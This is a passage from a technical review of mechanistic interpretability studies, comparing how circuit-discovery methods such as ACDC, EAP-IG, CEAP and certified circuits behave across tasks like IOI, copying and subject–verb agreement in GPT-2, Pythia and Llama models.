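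The counting condition is also hard to meet, because the number of cells grows exponentially with D. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head and MLP layer, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even with two intervals per entry, there are at least as many cells as circuits once D reaches 156, which takes only 78 sentences if two names are scored in each. A more detailed graph would allow more sentences, but with enough of them the number of cells would again reach the number of circuits.

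Additivity is also doubtful. The proof leaves out the normalization layers and treats edge contributions as fixed, even though the circuits in the experiments lack about 97% of the network's edges. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports direct evidence of interaction in the IOI circuit, where removing the three main name movers together with the backup name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The theorem describes one way several circuits could arise, but the experiments are much better evidence that they exist in GPT-2.

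### Are both circuits active in the intact network?

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* claims that both circuits can do the task and, more strongly, that such circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". The scores of the complements give some reason to doubt the stronger claim. The complement of circuit A contains about 30,000 edges from outside circuit B, as well as 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges, all but the 96 that the two circuits share. Circuit B alone gets every sentence right, but this much larger network scores 46%.

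These numbers suggest that a circuit can do the task alone without being what the intact network uses to do it, though the paper does not draw this inference. If B did the task independently of A, it should have kept working when A was removed. B may depend on the 96 shared edges, in which case the circuits are less separate than their overlap suggests. Or the 30,000 other edges may interfere with B, in which case B works alone partly because they are absent.

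However, the search trained A's complement to fail, so A may include a few edges whose loss disrupts the network regardless of what else remains. Such edges exist, since removing two edges of the three-edge circuit brought the full network down to 31%. The complement's failure is therefore not good evidence that A drives the intact network either. Removing only the 96 shared edges, first from B and then from the full network, would help distinguish these explanations.

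The researchers also use the claim that both circuits are active to distinguish their finding from earlier reports of redundancy, in which backup components seemed to act only after the main ones were damaged. The best-known example is the backup name movers, which keep the logit difference almost unchanged when the main name movers are ablated. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, researchers removed the main heads but held the heads they had identified as backups at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell sharply. So performance normally survives the ablation because the backup heads change their outputs.

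*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B. When the researchers knocked out one layer, another increased its effect. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Chinchilla was trained without it.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. They traced part of it to the final normalization layer, which rescales the remaining signal, and part to small sets of neurons.

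It is hard to tell from the experiments whether circuits A and B differ from such spare parts. The test of each circuit set about 96% of the network's edges to zero, which is far more damage than removing three heads. Parts that do little in the intact network may do much more when almost everything else is gone. A circuit's accuracy in isolation therefore doesn't show whether it was active all along or became active because of the test.

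Backup components also may not really stay inactive until others are removed. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of self-repair on IOI to the two negative name movers, which are already active in the intact network and suppress the name that the name movers predict. Once the name movers are removed, these heads suppress that name less, so the correct name's logit falls less than it otherwise would.

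Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this idea to backup heads. Instead of deleting a component, they vary its signal gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value on a matched input with the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measure how much a later component contributes to the right answer, and fit the line

contribution = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the varied signal. If γ is negative, the later component counteracts the signal in the normal network and does so less as the signal weakens. On IOI, they varied two name movers and studied ten later heads. Seven fitted the line, five of them backup name movers, and γ was negative for all seven. It was −0.89 for head 10.7 and −0.13 for the next strongest.

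On this account, backup heads respond to the name movers all the time, rather than switching on when the name movers fail, and ablation reveals this response. The evidence that the response follows a straight line is limited, because the extra test values lay between the values used to fit the line, and other smooth curves would also pass the test. Two other backup heads showed no measurable response.

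*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found a gradual response, in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup response grew and copy suppression faded. When they cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads, the backups did not respond in the same way, so at least some of the response must depend on indirect routes.

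If compensation is gradual, the network's parts may not divide cleanly into active and dormant. It would then be more useful to ask how much each circuit contributes to the intact network's answer. Researchers could start by comparing what circuit B's edges carry when it runs alone with what they carry in the intact network. A large difference would mean that B does something alone that it does not normally do.

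## Copying circuits in Pythia that differ in structure but not in function

The low-overlap IOI circuits in GPT-2 have different edges but might still do the task in the same way. Makou and colleagues looked into this possibility with a simpler task, copying, and concluded that their circuits differed in structure but not in function.

### Changing only how common the words are

Each sequence in the task contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target, because it followed those five words the first time. Researchers have a good account of how transformers do this. One head records at each position which token came just before it. A later head, called an induction head, finds an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

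Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. Each band had 703 lowercase words with the same mix of lengths. They drew all the words in a sequence from one band or, in a fifth condition, from all four in natural proportions. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so only the inputs differ between conditions.

They ran ACDC three times per condition on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using fresh sequences each time, which gave 75 circuits. Edges outside a circuit carried activations from a corrupted input in which random words replaced the five repeated words. They chose one pruning cut-off for each model, using the mixed condition. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band, and their circuits kept at least 80% of that accuracy. The smallest model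 copied correctly only 30–67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

Circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band:

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

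The gap is statistically reliable in every model, and someone who ran ACDC once per band could easily have reported a special circuit for rare words. But the gap is tiny compared with the disagreement between circuits for the same band. Only about 1% of the edges that appeared in just one condition turned up in all three runs, compared with 57–82% of the edges that all five conditions shared.

### Running circuits on each other's inputs

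A transfer test takes a circuit found in one condition and measures how well it works in another. If the circuits for rare words contained components that only rare words need, circuits for common words should fail on rare words.

The circuits mostly did not differ in function. In the four larger models, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92–97% on the two more common bands. Circuits from the more common bands scored 83–92% on the rarer ones in three of these models and 72% in Pythia-1.4B. Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since circuits for rare words tend to be larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Rare words are also harder for Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the rarest band scored only 80% on that same band. Circuits from different runs on the same band were even more interchangeable. They kept 99–102% of their accuracy on another run's sequences,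 although in Pythia-1.4B only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs.

To find out which edges matter, Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions share. These alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. They then added edges specific to one band and compared the gains:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the band's own condition

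In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%.

In every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuit, yet Makou and colleagues report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing to closing that gap. The most likely explanation is that the test added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including those it shares with some other bands. Broad transfer would then be less surprising, though it would still be evidence against specialized circuits.

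The edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions close much more of the gap to the full circuit than those that appear in all five. In the four larger models, they close at least 99% of it. The 20 IOI circuits in GPT-2 had only 11 edges in common, but there may likewise be a larger set of edges that each appear in most of them.

As we would expect, every head that Makou and colleagues classified as an induction head in Pythia-1B takes part in edges shared by all five conditions, as do seven of the eight in Pythia-410M.

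### How strong is the evidence for one function?

The added edges still helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues argue that this small advantage is an artefact of resample ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so there was hardly anything to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in these models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. The same caution applies here that they give elsewhere, that two ablations do not necessarily disagree just because a result is significant under only one of them.

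They also tested whether the models represent rare and common words interchangeably. They replaced the residual stream at the last position of one sequence with the one from another sequence, and checked whether the model gave the second sequence's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band, to within 0.4 points.

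However, these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, near the end of the network. By then, the residual stream may already contain the answer, and replacing it would change the output however the model had found that answer. The test therefore shows that the bands share a format for the answer, but it does not establish that they compute it in the same way.

Agreement on individual sequences is less impressive than agreement on accuracy. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of sequences. Pairs from different bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band, which is further evidence against specialization by frequency. Two circuits that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The circuits in these models averaged 88–96% accuracy, so unrelated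 mistakes would give 79–92% agreement. Different circuits may therefore be failing on largely different sequences. If they all implemented the same computation, we would expect their mistakes to coincide more often.

### Keeping a node's other edges

These differences are easy to miss if the test keeps edges outside the circuit. Edge-level evaluation ablates all such edges. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. If the search selected only one edge from a layer 2 head, to a head in layer 9, the source-level test would also let the layer 2 head send its normal output to every other later component.

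In Pythia-1.4B, the edges shared by all five conditions score about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. This 85-point difference is the largest that Makou and colleagues found, and the smallest was 22 points, in Pythia-70M. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, already averaged 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could not have raised their scores nearly as much.

Makou and colleagues call the difference "inflation". That is fair if the claim is that particular edges do the task, because the source-level score is then too lenient, as node ablation was for the edges of the IOI circuit. The source-level score is reasonable if the claim is only about which heads and MLP layers matter. But it can't be used to test whether two sets of edges are interchangeable, since it restores many of the edges on which they differ.

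### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

A method that never detects specialization would also have produced these results. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue at the start of each prompt indicating which rule applied. Under the first rule, the model had to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the last token. Under the second, it had to ignore the context and look up the last token in a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads broke copying but not table lookup, and ablating MLP layers did the reverse. Makou and colleagues ran the full set of extraction and transfer tests on these six.

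| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Result of transfer | 99.9% of accuracy kept | 57.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |

Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the tests can detect two mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention and the other on MLP layers. This is an easy case, because Makou and colleagues excluded the seventh model, whose memorized rule also used attention. Two mechanisms that share most of their heads would be harder to tell apart.

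They also repeated the main experiment on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" when a noun closer to the verb differs in number from the subject. They could match word lengths in only three bands. Transfer efficiency was 94–99%, and edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage for a circuit's own band, of 1.9 points. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger here, and the transfer asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models, so neither the size difference nor the asymmetry seems to be a general effect of frequency. They did not repeat the swaps between residual streams or the source-level comparison.

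The study is also limited to one model family and one kind of variation in the inputs. Three runs per condition give imprecise estimates of overlap, and Makou and colleagues recommend at least five for models with a billion or more parameters. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all token positions at once, so the transfer test would miss the difference if rare and common words use the same edge at different positions. We also don't know whether the results would hold for circuits made of features, the directions in activation space that researchers try to match to single concepts.

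### One mechanism with many descriptions

Makou and colleagues think that ACDC samples from a class of interchangeable subgraphs. When several edges can do the same job, like the inputs to an OR gate, ACDC keeps only some of them, and small differences in the data determine which. Edges found in only one band fit this account, because most of them fell near or below the cut-off for inclusion when Makou and colleagues ranked edges by a separate gradient-based measure of importance.

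On this position, the underdetermination view is right that the evidence does not single out one set of edges, but this does not mean the mechanism is unknown. If every circuit in the class does the same computation, choosing one over another is like choosing one of several correct descriptions.

Makou and colleagues say their evidence directly supports the conclusions that the search is unstable and that several subgraphs work. They say independent pathways, in which the intact model runs several complete copies of the computation side by side, are only one possible explanation. To establish that such pathways exist, researchers would have to ablate several of the circuits in a targeted way.

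The position also needs an account of what the "one mechanism" is. It cannot just be the ability to give the right answers, because the XOR circuits all did that and still supported conflicting predictions about ablations. Identifying the mechanism with a set of heads and MLP layers is not enough either, because in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating such circuits damaged other tasks almost as much as their own.

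The best candidate is the algorithm, which finds where the current token occurred before and copies what came next. The evidence for it comes largely from earlier research on induction heads, because transfer tests alone do not show which algorithm a circuit uses. Even at this level, the model's answer settles later for rare words (78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61–72%). Whether rare words use the same mechanism in later layers or a slightly different one depends on how detailed the description is.

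### Several mechanisms in one task

Copying may support the idea of a single mechanism more than most tasks do. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found much less transfer on other tasks.

They began by showing that a search can merge two mechanisms without any sign of trouble in the faithfulness score. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found circuits for addition and for entity binding, which means recalling which object is in which box. They then ran the search on an equal mixture of the two tasks, with each circuit limited to 5% of the model's edges. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model:

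| Inputs used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Finding a single faithful circuit therefore does not prove that the model uses only one mechanism.

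The same thing could happen within a task if a model handles the task's examples in different ways. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of each task, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two, and ran transfer tests between them in up to three models. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

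| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence copying | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Every copying pair transferred in both directions, as we would expect from Makou and colleagues' results. For IOI, only 3 of 21 pairs did.

The seven pairs that transferred neither way are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is more ambiguous, since a circuit for adding three numbers may work for two because the harder problem uses everything the easier one does and more. Overlap did little to distinguish these cases. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. This supports Makou and colleagues' advice not to infer a difference in function from a difference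 in edges.

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which estimates how much each edge matters on each example, groups examples with similar patterns, and finds a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, the method put most examples of the two variants into separate groups. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits also clearly worked on different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers also specified the number of groups in these tests, which they would not know for a new task. They treat the groups only as hypotheses about mechanisms.

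For IOI, one hypothesis is that the order of the names matters. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence. The method starts from a head that attends to a particular token and identifies which earlier components caused it to do so. It splits each component's output into directions that the head can read, called signals, and removes the most influential ones until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. It then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals. An edge in such a circuit is a particular signal from one component to another, so two circuits can differ even if they connect the same heads.

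In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clearly separate groups, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, they grouped by the wording of the sentence instead. The GPT-2 small result fits the IOI retest, where the circuit's score also depended on name order.

The most striking difference was at head 9.9, one of the name movers. It copies the right name in both groups, but the signals that direct its attention differ greatly. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the answer is the first name, this mark doesn't help, and the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive, but the difference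 between the signals does not depend on the descriptions.

This is almost the reverse of the copying result, where different edges seemed to serve the same algorithm. Here the same head uses different information to do the same job. GPT-2 has one mechanism for IOI if we describe it as "copy the name that is not repeated", but it seems to have at least two ways of recognizing that name. Franco and colleagues did not run a transfer test between the groups, which would show whether the signals used for one name order are enough for the other.

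## How much circuits change when the data are resampled

Makou and colleagues' copying circuits varied from run to run even when the words came from the same frequency band, because each run used new sequences. In their statistical paper, Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should expect this variation because a circuit is an estimate made from a sample, like an opinion poll result. They argue that it should come with a measure of how much it would change with a new sample.

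### From sentences to a list of edges

On this view, circuit discovery has three steps. The first applies the usual measure of a component's effect to a single edge e and a single pair of inputs, a clean x and a corrupted x′:

effect(e, x, x′) = m(network on x, with e carrying its value on x′) − m(network on x)

The second averages this over the population of input pairs that the circuit is supposed to explain:

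S(e) = average of effect(e, x, x′) over all pairs (x, x′) in the population

Researchers estimate S(e) by Ŝ(e), the average over the pairs in their dataset. The third step turns the scores into a circuit:

circuit = the k edges with the largest |Ŝ(e)|, without those that lead nowhere

Méloux and colleagues started by choosing k = 30 edges and raised k until the chosen edges included a path from input to output. The procedure removes edges that are not on such a path, so a finished circuit can have far fewer than 30 edges.

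They calculated exact edge effects in GPT-2 small for two tasks, IOI and "greater-than". In the "greater-than" task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was typically about half the mean effect. In the gradient estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

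These figures describe single inputs, and averaging over many inputs greatly reduces the variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent sentences has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. If the two are equal, the standard error is 10%. That is precise enough to identify the strongest edges, but not to rank edges whose scores are nearly equal, and which edges pass the cut-off depends on that ranking. EAP's scores were also generally smaller than the exact effects. More data can't correct this systematic error, which only a better estimator would remove.

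### Resampling the data

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the circuits vary by repeating the search on bootstrap resamples, newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. Bootstrap resampling draws from the original dataset with replacement, so some examples repeat and about 37% are missing. The search method was EAP-IG, which improves on EAP by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Averaged over models and tasks, the Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

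The averages hide large differences. In this table, "error" is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different predictions:

| Task | Model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
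| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |

The perfect overlap in the last row is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because GPT-2's agreement circuit had just one edge in seven of the eight settings Méloux and colleagues tried. The paraphrase average also leaves out subject–verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task that all three averages include, the index is 0.43 for bootstrap resampling, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrase.

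Méloux and colleagues take the gap as a sign that particular edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism survives a change of prompts. But bootstrap samples and fresh samples should vary by about the same amount if the datasets had the same size and source. Something else seems to have differed between the two experiments, since the Llama circuits for IOI had errors of 66–69% in one and 15–22% in the other. The experiments may not have used the same sentences, because Méloux and colleagues had both a ready-made IOI dataset and a sentence generator.

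They also found less stability in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small and concluded that circuit discovery gets harder as models grow. However, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, found similar circuits when it repeated its search on three discovery sets. In four models, three of which have three or four billion parameters, the circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0 and were equally faithful.

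### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues then kept the task fixed and varied the search itself. For greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, their reference circuit came from EAP-IG with mean ablation, with an edge's scores combined by adding them up. It had 28 edges and an error of 19%. The number of shared edges below follows from the circuit sizes and Jaccard indices that they report:

| Search, all with resample ablation | Edges | Shared with the reference | Jaccard index | Error |
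|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, scores summed | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, median score | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 20% |
| EAP, scores summed | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 20% |
| EAP-IG on activations, scores summed | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 20% |

Changing only the ablation produced a 16-edge circuit that lies entirely inside the reference, much as one X-Proportion circuit lay inside the other. Keeping that ablation but combining the scores with a median instead of a sum changed the circuit far more. The resulting 10-edge circuit shares three edges with the reference, so it can share at most three with the 16-edge circuit. A sum gives a lot of weight to a few very large scores, which a median ignores.

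The last row uses a different version of the estimator. Standard EAP-IG moves the input in steps from corrupted to clean, while this version moves the internal activations directly. Both are meant to approximate the same effects, but their circuits share at most four edges. This difference is approximation error, a kind of estimation noise, and calculating the effects exactly would show which version is closer.

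Changing the strength of an intervention is different from resampling the data. When Méloux and colleagues added noise to the token embeddings, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small depended on the noise amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. They acknowledge that changing the amplitude changes the question being studied, because the components that respond to a small disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one.

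Even when many settings were varied at once, only 464 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small appeared in any of the 330 circuits found for the greater-than task. The most common edge was in 91.5% of the circuits, while about half of the 464 were in fewer than 10%.

### How good were these circuits?

Low overlap between two circuits is more informative if both work. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits from the seven settings had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69–82% of inputs. Two of them shared only one edge, but neither explains the behaviour, so this is weak evidence about whether several good explanations exist.

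The greater-than circuits look better, with errors of about 20%, but the errors are suspiciously similar. Méloux and colleagues found five circuits for that task with resample ablation. All five had an error of 20%, whichever edges they contained, and their output probabilities were equally far from the full model's. On IOI, all five resample circuits had an error of 69%. In GPT-2 small, an IOI circuit with 5 edges had an error of 10%, and one with 20 edges had an error of 11%.

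The simplest explanation is that such small circuits hardly affect the output. Nearly all of the network carries corrupted activations, and the error may mostly reflect how often those activations lead to the same prediction as the clean ones. Scoring an empty circuit would test this. If its error is also 20%, the low overlap in the table is between circuits that have almost no effect on the output.

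Wu and colleagues use a measure that avoids this problem in their paper on variance. They subtract the corrupted result from both the circuit's score and the model's:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted input)) ÷ (m(full network) − m(corrupted input))

Faithfulness is scored so that an empty circuit gets 0 and the full network gets 1, and unfaithfulness is the distance from 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, average unfaithfulness stayed above 0.2 even when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence, with up to 6,000 edges. A few extreme sentences can inflate that average, but the result still suggests that a circuit of 5 or 20 edges is unlikely to be faithful.

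### What instability can and cannot show

Méloux and colleagues distinguish estimator instability, which they measured, from non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data. In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices between bootstrap circuits sometimes formed several clusters. A search that switched between a few distinct circuits would produce this pattern, but so could a handful of edges near the cut-off.

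They also distinguish two sources of variation in edge scores. Some comes from the gradient approximation, and better methods could reduce it. The rest reflects real differences in how much an edge matters from one sentence to another. For example, GPT-2 might recognize the right name differently depending on the order of the names. More data makes the average score more precise but doesn't reduce these differences between sentences.

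Stability is also inconclusive. A Jaccard index of 1 shows that the search is repeatable, but the network may still have other circuits that pass the same test. With unlimited data, EAP-IG would give every edge a fixed score and, barring ties, return the same list each time. This would happen even if other circuits existed, because EAP-IG does not search for them.

How much unstable edges matter also depends on how the circuit is used. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in Gemma-2-2B to build steering vectors, which shift a model's activations in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. With two independent samples of examples, the circuits for reducing sycophancy had a Jaccard index of 0.58, but the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. On a second task, the edges overlapped more (0.77) and the vectors were slightly less alike (0.90). The paper attributes the vectors'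 stability to averaging over many features, so that a few different edges barely change each vector. This averaging helps steering, but it would also hide a real difference in mechanism.

### Tracing the variation to its source

Wu and colleagues traced part of the variation under resampling to a flaw in EAP-IG. The method multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average slope of the metric. This gives the edge a wrong score when the signal changes most at a point where the metric does not respond to it.

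In an example adapted from their proof, the input moves from corrupted to clean in three steps. Edge A's signal grows by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, while the slope of the metric is 1, then 0, then 1. Edge B's signal grows by 1 at every step, while the slope stays at 1/3.

| | Actual contribution | EAP-IG score |
|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 1/3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 | 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 |
| Edge B | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |

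EAP-IG ranks A first although B contributes more. Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, multiplies the change by the slope at each step and adds the results. In this case, that gives the actual contributions. They prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly whenever the edges' contributions are additive.

The researchers tested CEAP on four GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each of three tasks, they drew four samples of 1,000 examples from about 10,000, keeping prompts with different templates apart, and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples as much as EAP-IG's or more. Since both methods used the same amount of data, some of the earlier instability must have come from the estimator.

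However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful, so the faithfulness score gives no general reason to prefer them to EAP-IG's, even though they are more repeatable. Wu and colleagues suggest that ablating everything outside the circuit changes the path along which both methods calculated their scores, and that the resulting error outweighs CEAP's advantage.

Circuits still vary between phrasings when a better estimator is used. When Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had a Jaccard index of 0.13 with the one for "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the first prompt's circuit favoured singular verbs by 22 percentage points,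 while the full model favours plural verbs by 12. The second prompt's circuit mostly worked on the first prompt.

The split that Wu and colleagues found in the agreement task seems to conflict with the overlap of about 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase. But Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can blend several templates.

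Wu and colleagues conclude from the differences between templates that it is "impossible" to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They use that word in their conference abstract, but in the paper they say more cautiously that the goal may be unattainable. Their 30 agreement templates produced only two groups, which gives some grounds for optimism. If new templates usually fall into existing groups, a short list of circuits could cover most of the task.

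They also checked whether training a model with few connections would make it reuse one circuit across templates. They compared a sparse model with an ordinary one of similar accuracy on two coding tasks. The overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one for closing a quotation, and 0.39 in both for telling "else" from "elif". Among the sparse models, fewer connections brought more overlap between templates, but also between unrelated tasks.

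Wu and colleagues consider the variation in scores between individual sentences largely harmless. One agreement sentence had an unfaithfulness of 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 with a larger one. The worst scores mostly came from dividing by a response close to zero, which probably also caused the extreme scores in Miller and colleagues' IOI retest. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on sentences where the full model hardly responded.

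Division only partly explains the poor scores. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model responds weakly to a sentence, the most important edges lose more of their influence than the minor ones, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total. The poor scores on those sentences therefore partly reflect how much the circuit really leaves out.

### Keeping only the edges that survive

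Another approach is to leave unstable edges out. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example from the dataset with probability p, run an ordinary search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. The method includes an edge in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and excludes it if more than τ leave it out. Otherwise the method abstains, and the edge is also left out. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores edges by a similar vote, but varies the pruning settings instead of the data.

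The voting comes with a guarantee. Suppose two datasets differ in r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletions remove all of these, and the search then sees identical data. An edge's share of the votes can therefore differ between the two datasets by at most 1 − pʳ. If its share was above τ on the first dataset, it is still above one half on the second as long as

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p

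With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this allows one change to the dataset. With p = 0.99, it allows 59.

Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit stays the same under such changes, but they prove something weaker. With τ = 0.95, p = 0.6 and one changed example, the share of runs that include an edge could fall from just above 95% to 55%. That is still a majority, but the method would now abstain and drop the edge. The proof also doesn't cover edges on which the method abstained the first time, and these could enter the circuit.

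Another problem is that the largest guarantees rely on deleting 99% of the prompts. The language experiments used 100 prompts per task, so this leaves one prompt on average. If the deletions are independent, about 37% of runs have no prompts. An edge could then pass the lowest threshold used, more than 85% of the votes, only if the search also returned it when given no prompts.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG alone. Both methods' circuits reached 100% accuracy on IOI and greater-than, but the certified circuits used 12.9% of the network's edges instead of 30% on IOI, and 1% instead of 4% on greater-than. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for EAP-IG alone. Anani and colleagues report the best of nine combinations of τ and p for each test, which favours their method somewhat.

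They also tested image classifiers, where the circuits consist of neurons. Certified circuits in ResNet-101 averaged 95% accuracy across 100 classes of photograph, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. These results are odd evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful circuit should fail where the network fails. Each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every photograph "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles.

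The procedure is at least very repeatable. When Anani and colleagues reran it 40 times on the same photographs with new random deletions, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. Simple majority voting over the same runs gave less accurate circuits, so the strict threshold improves accuracy beyond what averaging alone achieves.

However, a strict threshold could also remove parts that the network needs. Suppose that in the OR gate, the search keeps A in half of the runs and B in the other half. Neither gets enough votes, so the certified circuit contains only C, which fails without an input. This risk is lower with EAP-IG, which scores each edge separately, than with a search like ACDC, which keeps only one of the two inputs. With a search like ACDC, researchers could look for redundancy first among the edges on which the method abstains.

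## Thousands of defensible settings applied to one task

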